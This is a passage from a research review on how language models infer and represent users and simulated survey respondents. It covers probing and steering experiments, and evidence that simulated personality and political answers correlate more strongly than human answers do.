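A year after the dashboard study, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the approach to several chatbots with publicly downloadable weights. They again found directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, and steered the chatbots along them as they answered 120 requests. In this workshop poster, the researchers also compared steering with stating the user's attribute in the text, and report that both had the same effects on the answers in all the models they tested. When they gradually raised the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items also changed gradually.

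That makes it less likely that the steered answers are an artefact of unnatural activations. If steering towards "low status" produces the advice that a user who says she is poor would get, the steering probably resembles something that happens in normal use. But a stated attribute is an easy case, and subtle cues might not work the same way. Chen and colleagues also call the analysis delicate because of confounding variables.

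They describe their method as causal mediation analysis, where cues in the user's messages change the user model, which then changes the answer. Probes test the link from cues to user model, and steering tests the link from user model to answer. But even if both links exist, the cues could mostly affect the answer in another way, for instance if the chatbot copies the tone of the message. To measure how much of the effect goes through the user model, researchers have to keep the cue, undo its effect on the activations that represent the user, and check whether the answer changes back.

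*What gives you away*, a LessWrong post, describes a user asking how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the probe's reading of the user's gender from male (0.88) to female (0.90), and the advice focused more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the reading back to male while keeping the emoji removed that framing. The design is right, but the test covers a single conversation and has no control that steers in a random direction. The probe also defaults so strongly to "male" that it gives "My husband and I" a 0.97 probability of being written by a man.

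### Compressing a user into 128 numbers

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided which group each user belonged to. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the language model's own guesses. Models answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as continent, education and trust in AI, based on about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts.

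They then trained two linear maps, A and B. For each conversation, A compresses the activations h into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah. B writes this list into a second copy of the model by changing its activations from h′ to h′ + Bv. The second copy is given a question about the user but not the conversation, so all its information about this user must come through the 128 numbers. The training rewards it for reproducing the original's answer.

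Probes could recover the model's guesses from v almost as well as from the full activations, which are 32 times as long. Steering v flipped 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for steering the full activations and 13% for a random direction. In Qwen3 8B, random directions flipped 27%, and steering v flipped about twice as many.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a compact summary that a model can use. It doesn't show that the model makes such a summary by itself, because Holmov and colleagues imposed the limit of 128 numbers. They also trained v only to answer questions about 13 attributes, so nothing in the training favoured keeping other facts about the user. The flip rates measure what the model guesses about a user, but the claim at issue is about how the model treats the user. On treatment, the study gives examples, such as a changed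 film recommendation, and reports that changing a user's inferred intent can change whether the model refuses a request.

Steering one attribute in Llama's representation of the user also flipped an average of 37% of its answers about the other twelve. Some of these flips may come from steering disturbing the model in general. But the attributes may also be linked inside the model, so that making the represented user richer also makes them better educated. Such links could make traits more strongly correlated in simulated people than in real people. The average flip rate can't distinguish these explanations, so one would have to check whether the other answers change in the stereotypical direction.

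Holmov and colleagues also tested probes in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues, trained on messages in which users state an attribute. In Llama, these probes had a macro F1 of 0.99 on such messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the model's guesses scored 0.72 on the messages and 0.70 on the conversations. This is somewhat encouraging for work on personas, because it suggests that a probe trained on inferred attributes can also work on stated ones.

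### Beliefs that show in the answers

When asked about a user, a model may give a guess that doesn't match how it treats that user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research organization Transluce therefore looked at what a model's answers assume about the user. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has apparently assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers call this a *revealed belief*. They sample several answers and have GPT-4.1-mini judge which value of an attribute, such as country of residence, each answer assumes, with "none of the above" as an option.

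They used revealed beliefs to train a *decoder*, a model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. They wrote instructions that reveal one of 80 user attributes, such as exercising a few times a month, and paired them with questions whose answers depend on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only the pairs where the chatbot's answer assumed the right value, which left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70B version. The decoder starts as a copy of the chatbot and learns to answer questions about what the chatbot assumes. Its input is the chatbot's activations, which replace some of the usual text, followed by the question.

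During training, the decoder gets activations only from the user's question, not from the instruction that reveals the attribute. A question about calories doesn't reveal how often someone exercises, so its words alone wouldn't help the decoder much. The chatbot must have carried the information over from the instruction. This avoids much of the wording problem with role-played conversations, although the chatbot might have carried over the instruction's wording rather than a fact about the user.

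On real conversations from PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the chatbot directly. It matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender did. For the 70B model, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, while direct questions were right 26% of the time when open-ended and 6% when multiple choice. This gap seems to be due more to the poor performance of direct questions than to the decoder's accuracy. Always guessing the most common gender would have scored 49.8% in Neplenbroek and colleagues' sample of PRISM.

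The beliefs a model reveals about a user can also depend on the request. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For PRISM, only requests for a Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary worked reasonably well, and only for gender in the 8B model. An assumption that appears in an obituary may not affect the model's salary advice.

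To test whether the chatbot uses what the decoder finds, the researchers adjusted the chatbot's activations until the decoder's prediction changed, say from "female" to "male", and checked whether the chatbot's behaviour changed too. When the decoder read only one middle layer, its prediction changed but the chatbot's behaviour changed much less. When it read every layer, both changed, though for attributes other than gender, the decoder's predictions matched the chatbot's behaviour less closely. The two versions identified attributes about equally accurately, so comparing their accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

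The decoder also worked on edits it had not seen in training. Using a method that traces which neurons contribute to an answer, Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons associated with France, 26 with India and 8 with South Korea. Turning up a set made the chatbot more likely to put that country in the user's biography box, and the decoder's answers tracked this change reasonably closely. This time the single-layer decoder did as well as the other. The test covers only three countries, and the neurons may represent France in general rather than the fact that the user is French. Turning them up while the user asks about a friend abroad would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

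*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Transluce method that puts a bottleneck between the chatbot and the decoder. An encoder reduces each token's activations to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, without access to the question the decoder will answer. The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the next stretch of web text. They then trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 user attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well as one with access to the uncompressed activations.

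A few concepts per token are therefore enough to recover such attributes, but the attributes are again broad categories, and this result doesn't test whether changing the representation changes behaviour. The link between concept and attribute can also be indirect. For a user described in the instructions as having male-pattern genetic predispositions, the relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis.

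### Salary advice in small and large models

Informal experiments by the researcher behind *What gives you away* also tested whether such assumptions affect advice. In Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised recommended salaries by 141%. This result has no random-direction control, and it shows how far steering can move the advice rather than how much a model's ordinary inferences about a user do. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' study of real conversations, salary recommendations differed by only a few hundred dollars between demographic groups.

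For GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, the author varied the conversations instead of steering the models. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended nearly the same salary to each, $147,500 and $145,000, though it later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT declined to estimate an income. Book and travel recommendations varied more. A chatty request with an emoji got more romance novels, while a blunter one got more science fiction and thrillers.

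The author guesses that later training has taught these models when to let a stereotype affect an answer, without removing the stereotype. That would fit the results, but so would the simpler explanation that Gemini worked out the income only when asked. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. Under either one, a large steering effect in a 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how a frontier model treats its users.

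### From the user to a person the model plays

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how a chatbot treats the person it is talking to, and most of the steering was done in small open models. Simulating a respondent is a different context, and context can greatly change the effect of steering. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same steering had opposite effects on a model's answers about chakras, depending on whether it was applied in an empty prompt or after a long conversation. A "conservative" direction found in chats with conservative users might therefore have a different effect, or none, when the model plays a conservative.

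*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* reports the closest result for a person the model plays. Steering made a model playing a chatbot user write more like a user, but the steering direction separates users from assistants and does not distinguish between individual users.

Researchers could test whether directions that represent the user also affect how a model plays other people. They could take the "child" direction from conversations with young users and apply it while the model plays an adult explaining the tides. A simpler but correct explanation would suggest that the direction still represents the listener. If the adult made mistakes typical of a child, that would suggest the direction also represents the person being played.

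## Predicting a person's other answers from one questionnaire

In questionnaire experiments, a model reads a person's answers to one questionnaire, then fills in others as that person would. This addresses two weaknesses of the chatbot experiments, because the model plays a person instead of talking to one, and researchers can compare its answers with the person's own. If the model reduces people to a few broad traits, its simulated scores should correlate with each other more strongly than human scores do. Two research groups found these stronger correlations in personality and well-being questionnaires, as others have for political opinions. The two groups disagree about how much of the difference arises only because the simulated answers lack the random noise in human answers.

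### Nine questionnaires from 20 answers

Liu and colleagues used data from 816 people in China who filled in ten questionnaires online during the COVID-19 pandemic. One questionnaire has 20 statements about the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (roughly, a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness. The other nine cover stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and people's sense of their future.

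For each person, the researchers gave a model only that person's 20 answers to one questionnaire, such as "Disagree" to "You are the life of the party" and "Agree" to "You have frequent mood swings". They asked the model to role-play the person and rate every statement in the other nine questionnaires. They tested 12 variants of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

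They then calculated how strongly each Big Five trait correlated with each of the other scales, first for the simulated people and then for the real ones, and fitted a straight line:

r_model = a + k × r_human

The *amplification slope* k is 1 if simulated correlations grow in step with human ones, and above 1 if they grow faster. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, k was 1.42, and the line explained 92% of the variation in the simulated correlations. Gemini therefore reproduced the pattern of which traits go together very well, but exaggerated how closely. If the intercept a is about zero, a human correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.57. Among the predicted scales, leaving out the Big Five, k was 1.41.

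All 12 variants had a k above 1. For Gemini, k barely changed when the researchers shuffled the 20 statements (1.41) or asked for one answer at a time (1.42), so the model wasn't just keeping its answers consistent within a single reply. A baseline that predicted answers from how similar the statements were in meaning had a k of 0.99 and explained only 52% of the variation, so that similarity doesn't explain the result well either.

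When Liu and colleagues added noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, k fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as the noise increased. With little noise, the regression amplified correlations about as much as the language models did, even though it has no internal model of a person.

The reason is that a regression predicts only the part of a score that the Big Five answers explain, and leaves out the rest. For a least-squares regression on the data it was fitted to,

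corr(x, ŷ) = corr(x, y) / R

where x is a Big Five score, y is the real score on another scale, ŷ is the predicted score and R is the correlation between y and ŷ. If the Big Five answers explain half the variance in a scale, then R = √0.5 = 0.71, and every correlation between a Big Five trait and that scale grows by a factor of 1.41.

We should therefore expect some amplification from any method that makes a best guess about each person. It becomes a distortion when researchers treat those best guesses as a sample of people, because real people also vary in ways that their Big Five answers don't predict. A k above 1 is also weak evidence for an internal summary, since a regression can produce one without any such summary.

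Liu and colleagues found that models with a higher k also predicted individuals better, and they take this as a sign that amplification is central to how the models make good predictions. A simpler explanation is that the models differ in how much their answers vary for reasons unrelated to the person. Such variation weakens the answers' correlations with the Big Five and with the person's real answers in the same proportion, so models that differ only in this way would all have the same ratio of k to accuracy. The published results for five models come close to this. In every condition the researchers tested, k is between 3.6 and 3.9 times the mean correlation between predicted and real scores.

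### What the models wrote before answering

Five of the 12 variants wrote out their reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues had other models read this reasoning and list the Big Five statements behind each prediction, then compared the lists with the weights of a regression trained on the human data.

The models and the regression agreed almost perfectly on traits, with a correlation of 0.981, but the correlation for individual statements was only 0.207. When the regression relied on neuroticism, so did the models, but they didn't distinguish well between the statements that measure it. A baseline using only similarity of meaning correlated with the regression at 0.787 for traits and 0.201 for statements, so the models did better than the baseline on traits but no better on statements.

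We would expect this pattern if the models condense people into traits. Two people can have the same neuroticism score, one because of mood swings and the other because of constant worry, and a model that uses only the trait will treat them alike. However, the low figure may partly result from using regression. Statements about the same trait tend to correlate, which makes it hard to determine by regression which of them matters most.

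The reasoning also contained short summaries of the person, such as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". The researchers extracted these summaries and ran the predictions again with the summary alone, the 20 scores alone, or both. The table gives k, followed in brackets by the mean correlation between predicted and real scores.

| Model | Summary only | Scores only | Both |
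|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.36 (0.361) | 1.38 (0.376) | 1.44 (0.402) |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.44 (0.395) | 1.52 (0.418) | 1.54 (0.421) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.51 (0.399) | 1.56 (0.432) | 1.61 (0.435) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.54 (0.403) | 1.62 (0.442) | 1.65 (0.445) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.33 (0.345) | 1.41 (0.374) | 1.44 (0.389) |

A summary of a few sentences therefore preserves nearly all of the amplified structure and most of the accuracy. But some summaries may contain part of the answer. The published example, from a prediction about risk perception, already states that the person often overestimates the probability of negative events. That is closer to a conclusion about the target questionnaire than to a general description of personality.

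A written summary does not by itself show that the model has an internal representation of the person. The summary is text in the model's reasoning, and a model that has written it can still use the original 20 scores. Researchers also disagree about whether written reasoning guides a model's answers or merely justifies them. The summary-only condition shows that the text is enough to produce similar answers, but not that a model with access to both the summary and the scores relies on the summary. One could test that by swapping in another person's summary, leaving the scores unchanged, and checking whether the answers follow the summary or the scores.

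The other seven variants amplified the correlations without writing any reasoning, so amplification doesn't require a written summary. These models might instead condense the person in their activations, or they might go straight from scores to answers, as the regression does. Liu and colleagues did not look at activations, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

### How much of the excess is missing noise?

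Liu and colleagues explain the amplification as noise filtering. On this benign account, a model simulating a person removes only the noise in that person's answers, such as the effects of distraction or mood, and keeps everything that is stable in them.

Their main evidence is Cronbach's α, a common measure of how consistently people answer the statements on a scale. For a scale with m statements,

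α = m / (m − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_T²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to one statement and σ_T² is the variance of the total score. It is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. The average was 0.75 for the real people and 0.87 for the models, and the models had the higher value on 16 of 18 scales.

A standard formula uses α to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error:

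r_corrected = r_observed / √(α₁ × α₂)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. When Liu and colleagues applied this correction to the human correlations but not the simulated ones, the slopes of all the models fell to around 1.0. They conclude that unreliable human answers account for most of the amplification.

The average reliabilities allow a rough check, starting from the slope of 1.41 among the predicted scales. Real scales differ in reliability, but if every human scale had α = 0.75, the correction would divide each human correlation by √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.75. The slope would then fall to 1.41 × 0.75 = 1.06, which agrees with the published result.

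But simulated scales aren't perfectly reliable either. Dividing the simulated correlations by 0.87 to correct them as well changes the slope to 1.41 × 0.75 / 0.87 = 1.22. The slope of 1.06, which corrects only the human correlations, suggests that simulated correlations are about as strong as human ones would be without measurement error. The slope of 1.22 suggests that the traits behind the simulated answers are still more closely related than those behind the human ones, and noise filtering doesn't explain why.

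A deeper problem with using α to measure noise is that it counts anything the statements on a scale don't share as error. On a conservatism scale, the flood-plain farmer's support for climate spending would lower α just as a careless answer would. The correction therefore removes stable individual differences along with the noise, and even a corrected slope of 1.0 wouldn't show that the models had kept those differences. Asking people the same questions twice would separate stable differences from noise, but the correction relies on a single round of answers.

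Liu and colleagues also tried two more direct tests. They first selected 309 people who had not rushed through any questionnaire. Comparing this group with the full sample gave a slope of 1.08. Careful answering strengthens correlations, as their explanation predicts, but the increase of 0.08 is only about a fifth of Gemini's 0.42. This suggests that rushed answers account for only a small part of the excess. Noise could still play a larger role, because careful people also have moods and misread statements.

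In the other test, they added random noise to the regression's predictions, which weakened the correlations between them. They call this near-causal evidence for their explanation, which seems too strong. Adding random noise to any set of scores weakens the correlations between them, whatever made those correlations strong, so the decline would look the same if the predictions had originally lacked individual differences rather than noise. The test also used a regression's predictions rather than a language model's answers.

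### When different scales blend together

If a simulation only removed noise, scales that measure different things should remain distinct. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 language models up to 11 facts about each employee, such as age, education and job role, but none of the employee's answers.

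One measure, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compares correlations between questions on different subscales with correlations between questions on the same subscale. A ratio above 0.85 suggests that two subscales are measuring nearly the same thing. The ratio exceeded 0.85 for 33% of subscale pairs among the real employees and for an average of 67% among the simulated ones.

Missing noise can't easily explain this difference. If noise weakens all correlations between questions by about the same factor, removing it leaves the ratio about the same. In a separate analysis, the estimated share of common variation in the answers that comes from one general factor was higher for the simulated employees in all four questionnaires, by 0.08 to 0.12 on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore treat high values of α as a possible warning sign, and score models by how close their α is to the human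 value.

They also trained a regression on the simulated employees and used it to predict the answers of real ones. It did worse than always guessing the average, with a mean R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a regression trained on real people. Clean data with a human structure would probably have done better. However, the simulated answers also varied less than human answers, and errors in their average level could make R² negative too.

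When the researchers switched a simulated person's role between employee and manager, the answers shifted by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. A model can apparently get the size of a group difference about right and still make each person's answers too consistent with each other.

These personas contained little detail, though, so the models may have had no other information to use. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two mechanisms, which they present as untested hypotheses. A model may reduce the persona to a single quality, such as "hardworking", and base every answer on it. Or it may choose a rating early on and reuse it for similar-sounding statements, which would not require a summary of the person.

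A richer persona helps only partly. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models large amounts of information about real individuals, including their earlier survey answers. The models predicted personality much better with this information than with demographics alone. They did nearly as well with a smaller selection of answers relevant to the Big Five, so relevance seems to matter more than quantity.

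In one of their studies, however, no set of simulated people showed *metric invariance* with the real ones, which requires every question to be tied to its trait equally strongly in both groups. More than half of the questions differed, often because the tie was stronger in the simulation. A lack of noise in the simulated answers could also cause this, so it is weaker evidence of blending than the Lithuanian result.

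Zhang and Ma also found that the models predicted the pattern of one person's answers across questions better than they predicted which people would score higher on a given question. The first task is easier because a model can do fairly well just by predicting that each person will agree with the statements most people agree with, while the second requires predicting how people differ.

### Rotating the questionnaires

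*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) most directly challenges the noise-filtering account. It uses data from 272 students in Taiwan who completed seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. Together, the questionnaires contain 114 statements and 16 subscales.

They put each questionnaire in the prompt in turn, not just the Big Five, and had the model answer the other six one statement at a time, recording the option with the highest probability. They then correlated the simulated scores with the students' real scores and compared the results with the correlations among the real scores.

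They tested seven pairs of open Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The smallest models weakened the human correlations, with slopes as low as 0.52, while larger models amplified them, with slopes of up to 1.53. Instruction tuning raised the slope by 0.22 on average. That fits the idea that assistant training contributes to amplification, but it isn't the only cause, since Qwen's 14-billion-parameter base model already had a slope of 1.28.

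Hsu and colleagues then corrected the human correlations for unreliable measurement, but again not the simulated ones. In the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the slopes stayed between 1.19 and 1.39. They argue that if noise filtering were the whole explanation, the correction would have brought the slopes down to about 1.

But this result depends heavily on which scores they correct. They got 1.19 to 1.39 by treating each of the seven questionnaires as one scale. The table shows the results when they use the 16 subscales instead, and when they then leave out the less reliable ones.

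| Scores used | Pairs of scales | Corrected slopes, models of at least 7 billion parameters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19 to 1.39 | 1.26 |
| All 16 subscales | 116 to 120 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Subscales with α of at least 0.60 | 62 to 66 | 0.78 to 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Subscales with α of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80 to 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Subscales with α of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22 to 1.36 | 1.30 |

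When all the subscales are included, the amplification disappears, and the simulated correlations even look too weak. Hsu and colleagues reasonably attribute this to their Big Five questionnaire, which has only two statements per trait. α is unstable for such short scales, and when it is too low, the correction is too large, which inflates the human correlations and lowers the slope.

That is a good reason to distrust the second row, but a weaker reason to distrust the fourth. Even when α is at least 0.70, the average slope is slightly below 1. It rises clearly above 1 only under the strictest cutoff, which leaves five subscales and ten correlations. The whole-questionnaire scores have a separate problem, because the mood questionnaire's total appears to combine positive and negative feelings.

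The two groups disagree less than it first seems. Liu and colleagues got slopes near 1 after correcting the scores for parts of questionnaires, and Hsu and colleagues got slopes near or below 1 at the closest comparable level. They suggest that the difference might come from the rotation, because it covers relations that a Big Five prompt doesn't constrain directly. The choice of scores seems at least as important, and neither study shows that amplification remains under every reasonable correction.

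Even a corrected slope above 1 wouldn't necessarily mean that a model exaggerates. As the regression shows, a best guess leaves out everything that can't be predicted from the prompt, which includes more than measurement error.

The simulation also had a distortion that the slope doesn't measure. The line's starting point a was positive, with a median of about 0.10 across the 14 variants, so scales that were uncorrelated among real students tended to be slightly positively correlated in the simulation. Noise filtering can't produce this, because the correction leaves a correlation of zero at zero. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the models might generally tend to agree with statements, or to answer as if traits go together, but they didn't test either explanation.

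### Looking for the structure in the activations

Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, making this one of the few studies of how models represent a simulated person rather than a user. They first found a direction in the activations for each of the 16 subscales. For loneliness, for example, they wrote personas with answers to all 114 statements, setting the loneliness answers to the highest or lowest value and the rest at random. The model then answered 20 open-ended questions as each persona, such as how it spends a weekend. They took the average difference in activations between the lonely and non-lonely personas as the direction for loneliness.

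They then checked whether related traits had similar directions. They measured the similarity between every pair of directions and compared the results with the human correlations using the Mantel r, an ordinary correlation between the entries of two tables, with a significance test that shuffles the labels of one table. A high value means that traits that go together in people also tend to have similar directions in the model.

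The table gives this value for six models, along with the slope of their answers and the slope from a probe.

| Model | Mantel r of directions | Slope of answers | Slope from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
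| Llama 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |

The larger instruction-tuned models have directions that resemble the structure of human personality, while none of the seven base models scores above 0.14 on this resemblance. Similar wording between the scales explains almost none of the resemblance. Because the backgrounds in the prompts are random, the other traits don't vary systematically with the one the researchers are manipulating. So if the direction for loneliness points away from the one for life satisfaction, the model must have learned that connection somewhere other than these prompts.

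Across all 14 variants, the Mantel r correlates with the slope of the answers at 0.68, and controlling for model size barely changes this. This suggests that models with more human-like directions also amplify more. But the 95% interval is wide (0.19 to 0.87), and the variants come from only two model families, so they aren't independent. The correlation is 0.90 among the seven instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the seven base models, but with so few models the difference could be due to chance.

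Qwen's 14B base model is an important exception. It substantially amplifies human correlations, but its directions hardly resemble human personality. Either amplification doesn't require a human-like structure, or the method fails to detect that structure in base models. The method could fail because the researchers derived the directions from text that the models wrote in character, and a base model may be worse at staying in character than at choosing a number on a questionnaire.

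Hsu and colleagues used probes to test whether the activations contain information about the answers a student would give to other questionnaires. They recorded the activations at the last token before the model chose its answer, and trained a regression on them to predict the student's *real* answer. The predictions were modestly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.29 between predicted and real subscale scores for instruction-tuned Llama 8B. The researchers then computed correlations between scales from the probe's predictions, and the resulting slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 in the nine models they probed.

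At first glance, this suggests that even small models amplify human correlations internally, but that the amplification doesn't appear in their answers. For Qwen 0.5B, the probe slope is 1.47 and the answer slope is 0.52. Hsu and colleagues call this gap *readout attenuation*.

The probe is itself a regression trained on human answers. If the activations merely retain the answers from the prompt, the probe can still learn from the students' data how loneliness relates to life satisfaction. Its predictions will then be amplified for the same reason as any regression's, even if the language model does not represent that relation. This would explain why the probe slopes vary so little between models of very different quality. A useful control would be the same regression trained directly on the answers in the prompt, which would serve as the wording floor for this task. The researchers did show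 that the slope falls to 0.25 when they shuffle the activations across students. The probe therefore needs information about the individual student, but it could get that from the answers in the prompt.

Their synthetic control supports this concern, since it shows that the probe itself can produce much of the amplification it measures. They generated artificial activations from the human correlations, so that the true slope was 1, and ran the same kind of probe on them. The estimated slopes were 1.03 to 1.11 when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, and 1.39 to 1.56 when the noise was ten times as strong as the signal.

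Hsu and colleagues tried to subtract this effect from each model's slope, which left slopes between −0.09 and 0.66. The adjusted slopes still had a correlation of 0.88 with the slopes of the answers. However, Hsu and colleagues estimated the amount of noise from the reliability of the trait directions, which is a different measurement, and they describe the adjusted values as approximate.

The gap between the probe's predictions and the models' answers also depends on format, because the probe predicts decimals and the models answer in whole numbers. Rounding the probe's predictions to whole numbers lowered their average slope from 1.60 to 0.71, below the average of 1.01 for the models' answers. When both are in whole numbers, the answers are on average more amplified than the probe's predictions, which is the opposite of readout attenuation.

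Only steering could show that the models use any of this. In exploratory tests, the researchers added a direction for one subscale while the model answered statements from the others, and measured the change in its expected answer. Holmov and colleagues had found that steering one attribute of a user often changed a model's guesses about the user's other attributes, but they had not established whether those changes followed human patterns. In one run of the exploratory tests, on instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the changes somewhat resembled the human correlations, with a Mantel r of 0.28 (p = 0.009). With directions from the contrasting personas, r was 0.14 and not significant. The strength of the effect varied between models without a clear trend, and another run on the same Llama model gave a weaker result.

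The conference-page abstract for Hsu and colleagues' paper suggests that differences in output mainly reflect how models read out their internal representations. The full paper makes the more limited claim that steering can change answers in this setup, and states that none of the experiments identify a causal path from the measured directions to the answers a model gives when it plays a student.

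## Simulated respondents compared with real ones

The personality studies estimated noise from a single round of answers, so they couldn't determine how much of the excess correlation came from missing noise. Asking the same people the same questions twice gives a better estimate. Bang and colleagues used surveys that did this to compare simulated Americans with real ones. They found that simulated political opinions correlate far too strongly with one another, even when the simulated answers contain more noise than human ones. Other researchers have tried to fix this by giving the model much more information about each person, which helps with some questions but hardly at all with others.

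### Publics that follow the party line

Bang and colleagues took their human answers from three US surveys. In a study of newspaper op-eds, 622 online workers answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. In the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), a national probability sample, 856 people answered 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, abortion and confidence in institutions. The GSS retest figures come from an older panel, with a two-year gap between answers. In a study of federal spending, 1,284 people rated five areas of spending, most of them twice.

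The persona prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, answered each question separately. OpenAI's closed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was given only the op-ed survey and answered all of a persona's questions in one call.

The table shows each simulated figure divided by the human one. The first column instead gives the ratio between two separate groups of real people, which is as close to 1 as a perfect simulation could be expected to get.

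| | Two human samples | Qwen, three surveys | Gemma, three surveys | GPT-6.1 Sol, one survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 0.98–1.08 | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 0.98–1.09 | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 1.01–1.20 | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 1.00–1.04 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |

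None of the simulated figures falls within the human range. In the simulations, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, are 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party explains 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. This consistency makes the simulated publics look as if everyone were politically engaged. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that ideological consistency is concentrated among the politically engaged.

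GPT-6.1 Sol is the most extreme case on every measure, but its result is harder to interpret because it answered all 14 questions in one reply. It may have kept its answers consistent with each other, which the other two models had no chance to do. In Liu and colleagues' personality study, asking for one answer at a time made almost no difference to Gemini, but GPT may behave differently.

Missing noise, which Liu and colleagues proposed as the explanation for the excess in personality, can't explain it for Qwen. After Bang and colleagues adjusted Qwen's answers to the op-ed survey to match the overall human percentages, the answers were noisier than people's, with only 62% of the human retest reliability. Yet the correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.54 times as strong as in people's answers. When the researchers made Qwen's answers as reliable as human ones, the ratio rose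 to 1.93.

For GPT, noise explains a little of the 4.65 ratio. GPT's reliability before any adjustment was 1.38 times the human value. Removing noise strengthens correlations roughly in proportion to reliability, so the difference in noise would account for a factor of about 1.38, leaving a factor of about 3.4 (4.65 / 1.38) unexplained.

This is stronger evidence of distortion than the personality questionnaires provide, but it is weak evidence that the model condenses people, because party and ideology were the only political facts in the prompt.

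### Noise in place of individual opinions

When researchers notice that their simulated people are too alike, they usually raise the temperature (a setting that makes unlikely answers more probable), tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or add a life story to the persona. All three seem to work if one looks only at correlations.

Bang and colleagues checked retest reliability as well. They adjusted every method's answers to match the human percentages within each party, a step they call calibration, and summarized the difference between the simulated and human correlations as a single error. These are the results for Qwen on the op-ed survey:

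| Method | Correlation error | Retest reliability (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two human samples | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic persona | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| Life story written by the model | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Life stories matched to respondents afterwards | 1.87 | 0.59 |
| Demographic persona, made consistent | 2.54 | 0.94 |
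| Life story written by the model, made consistent | 2.29 | 0.99 |

Most of the remedies lower the error, but their personas reach only 33% to 59% of the human level of reliability. As in the last row of the earlier table of illustrative variances, noise brings the correlations closer to the human level without making the simulated people more individual. When the researchers removed the noise (the last two rows of this table), the correlation error rose well above that of the plain demographic persona.

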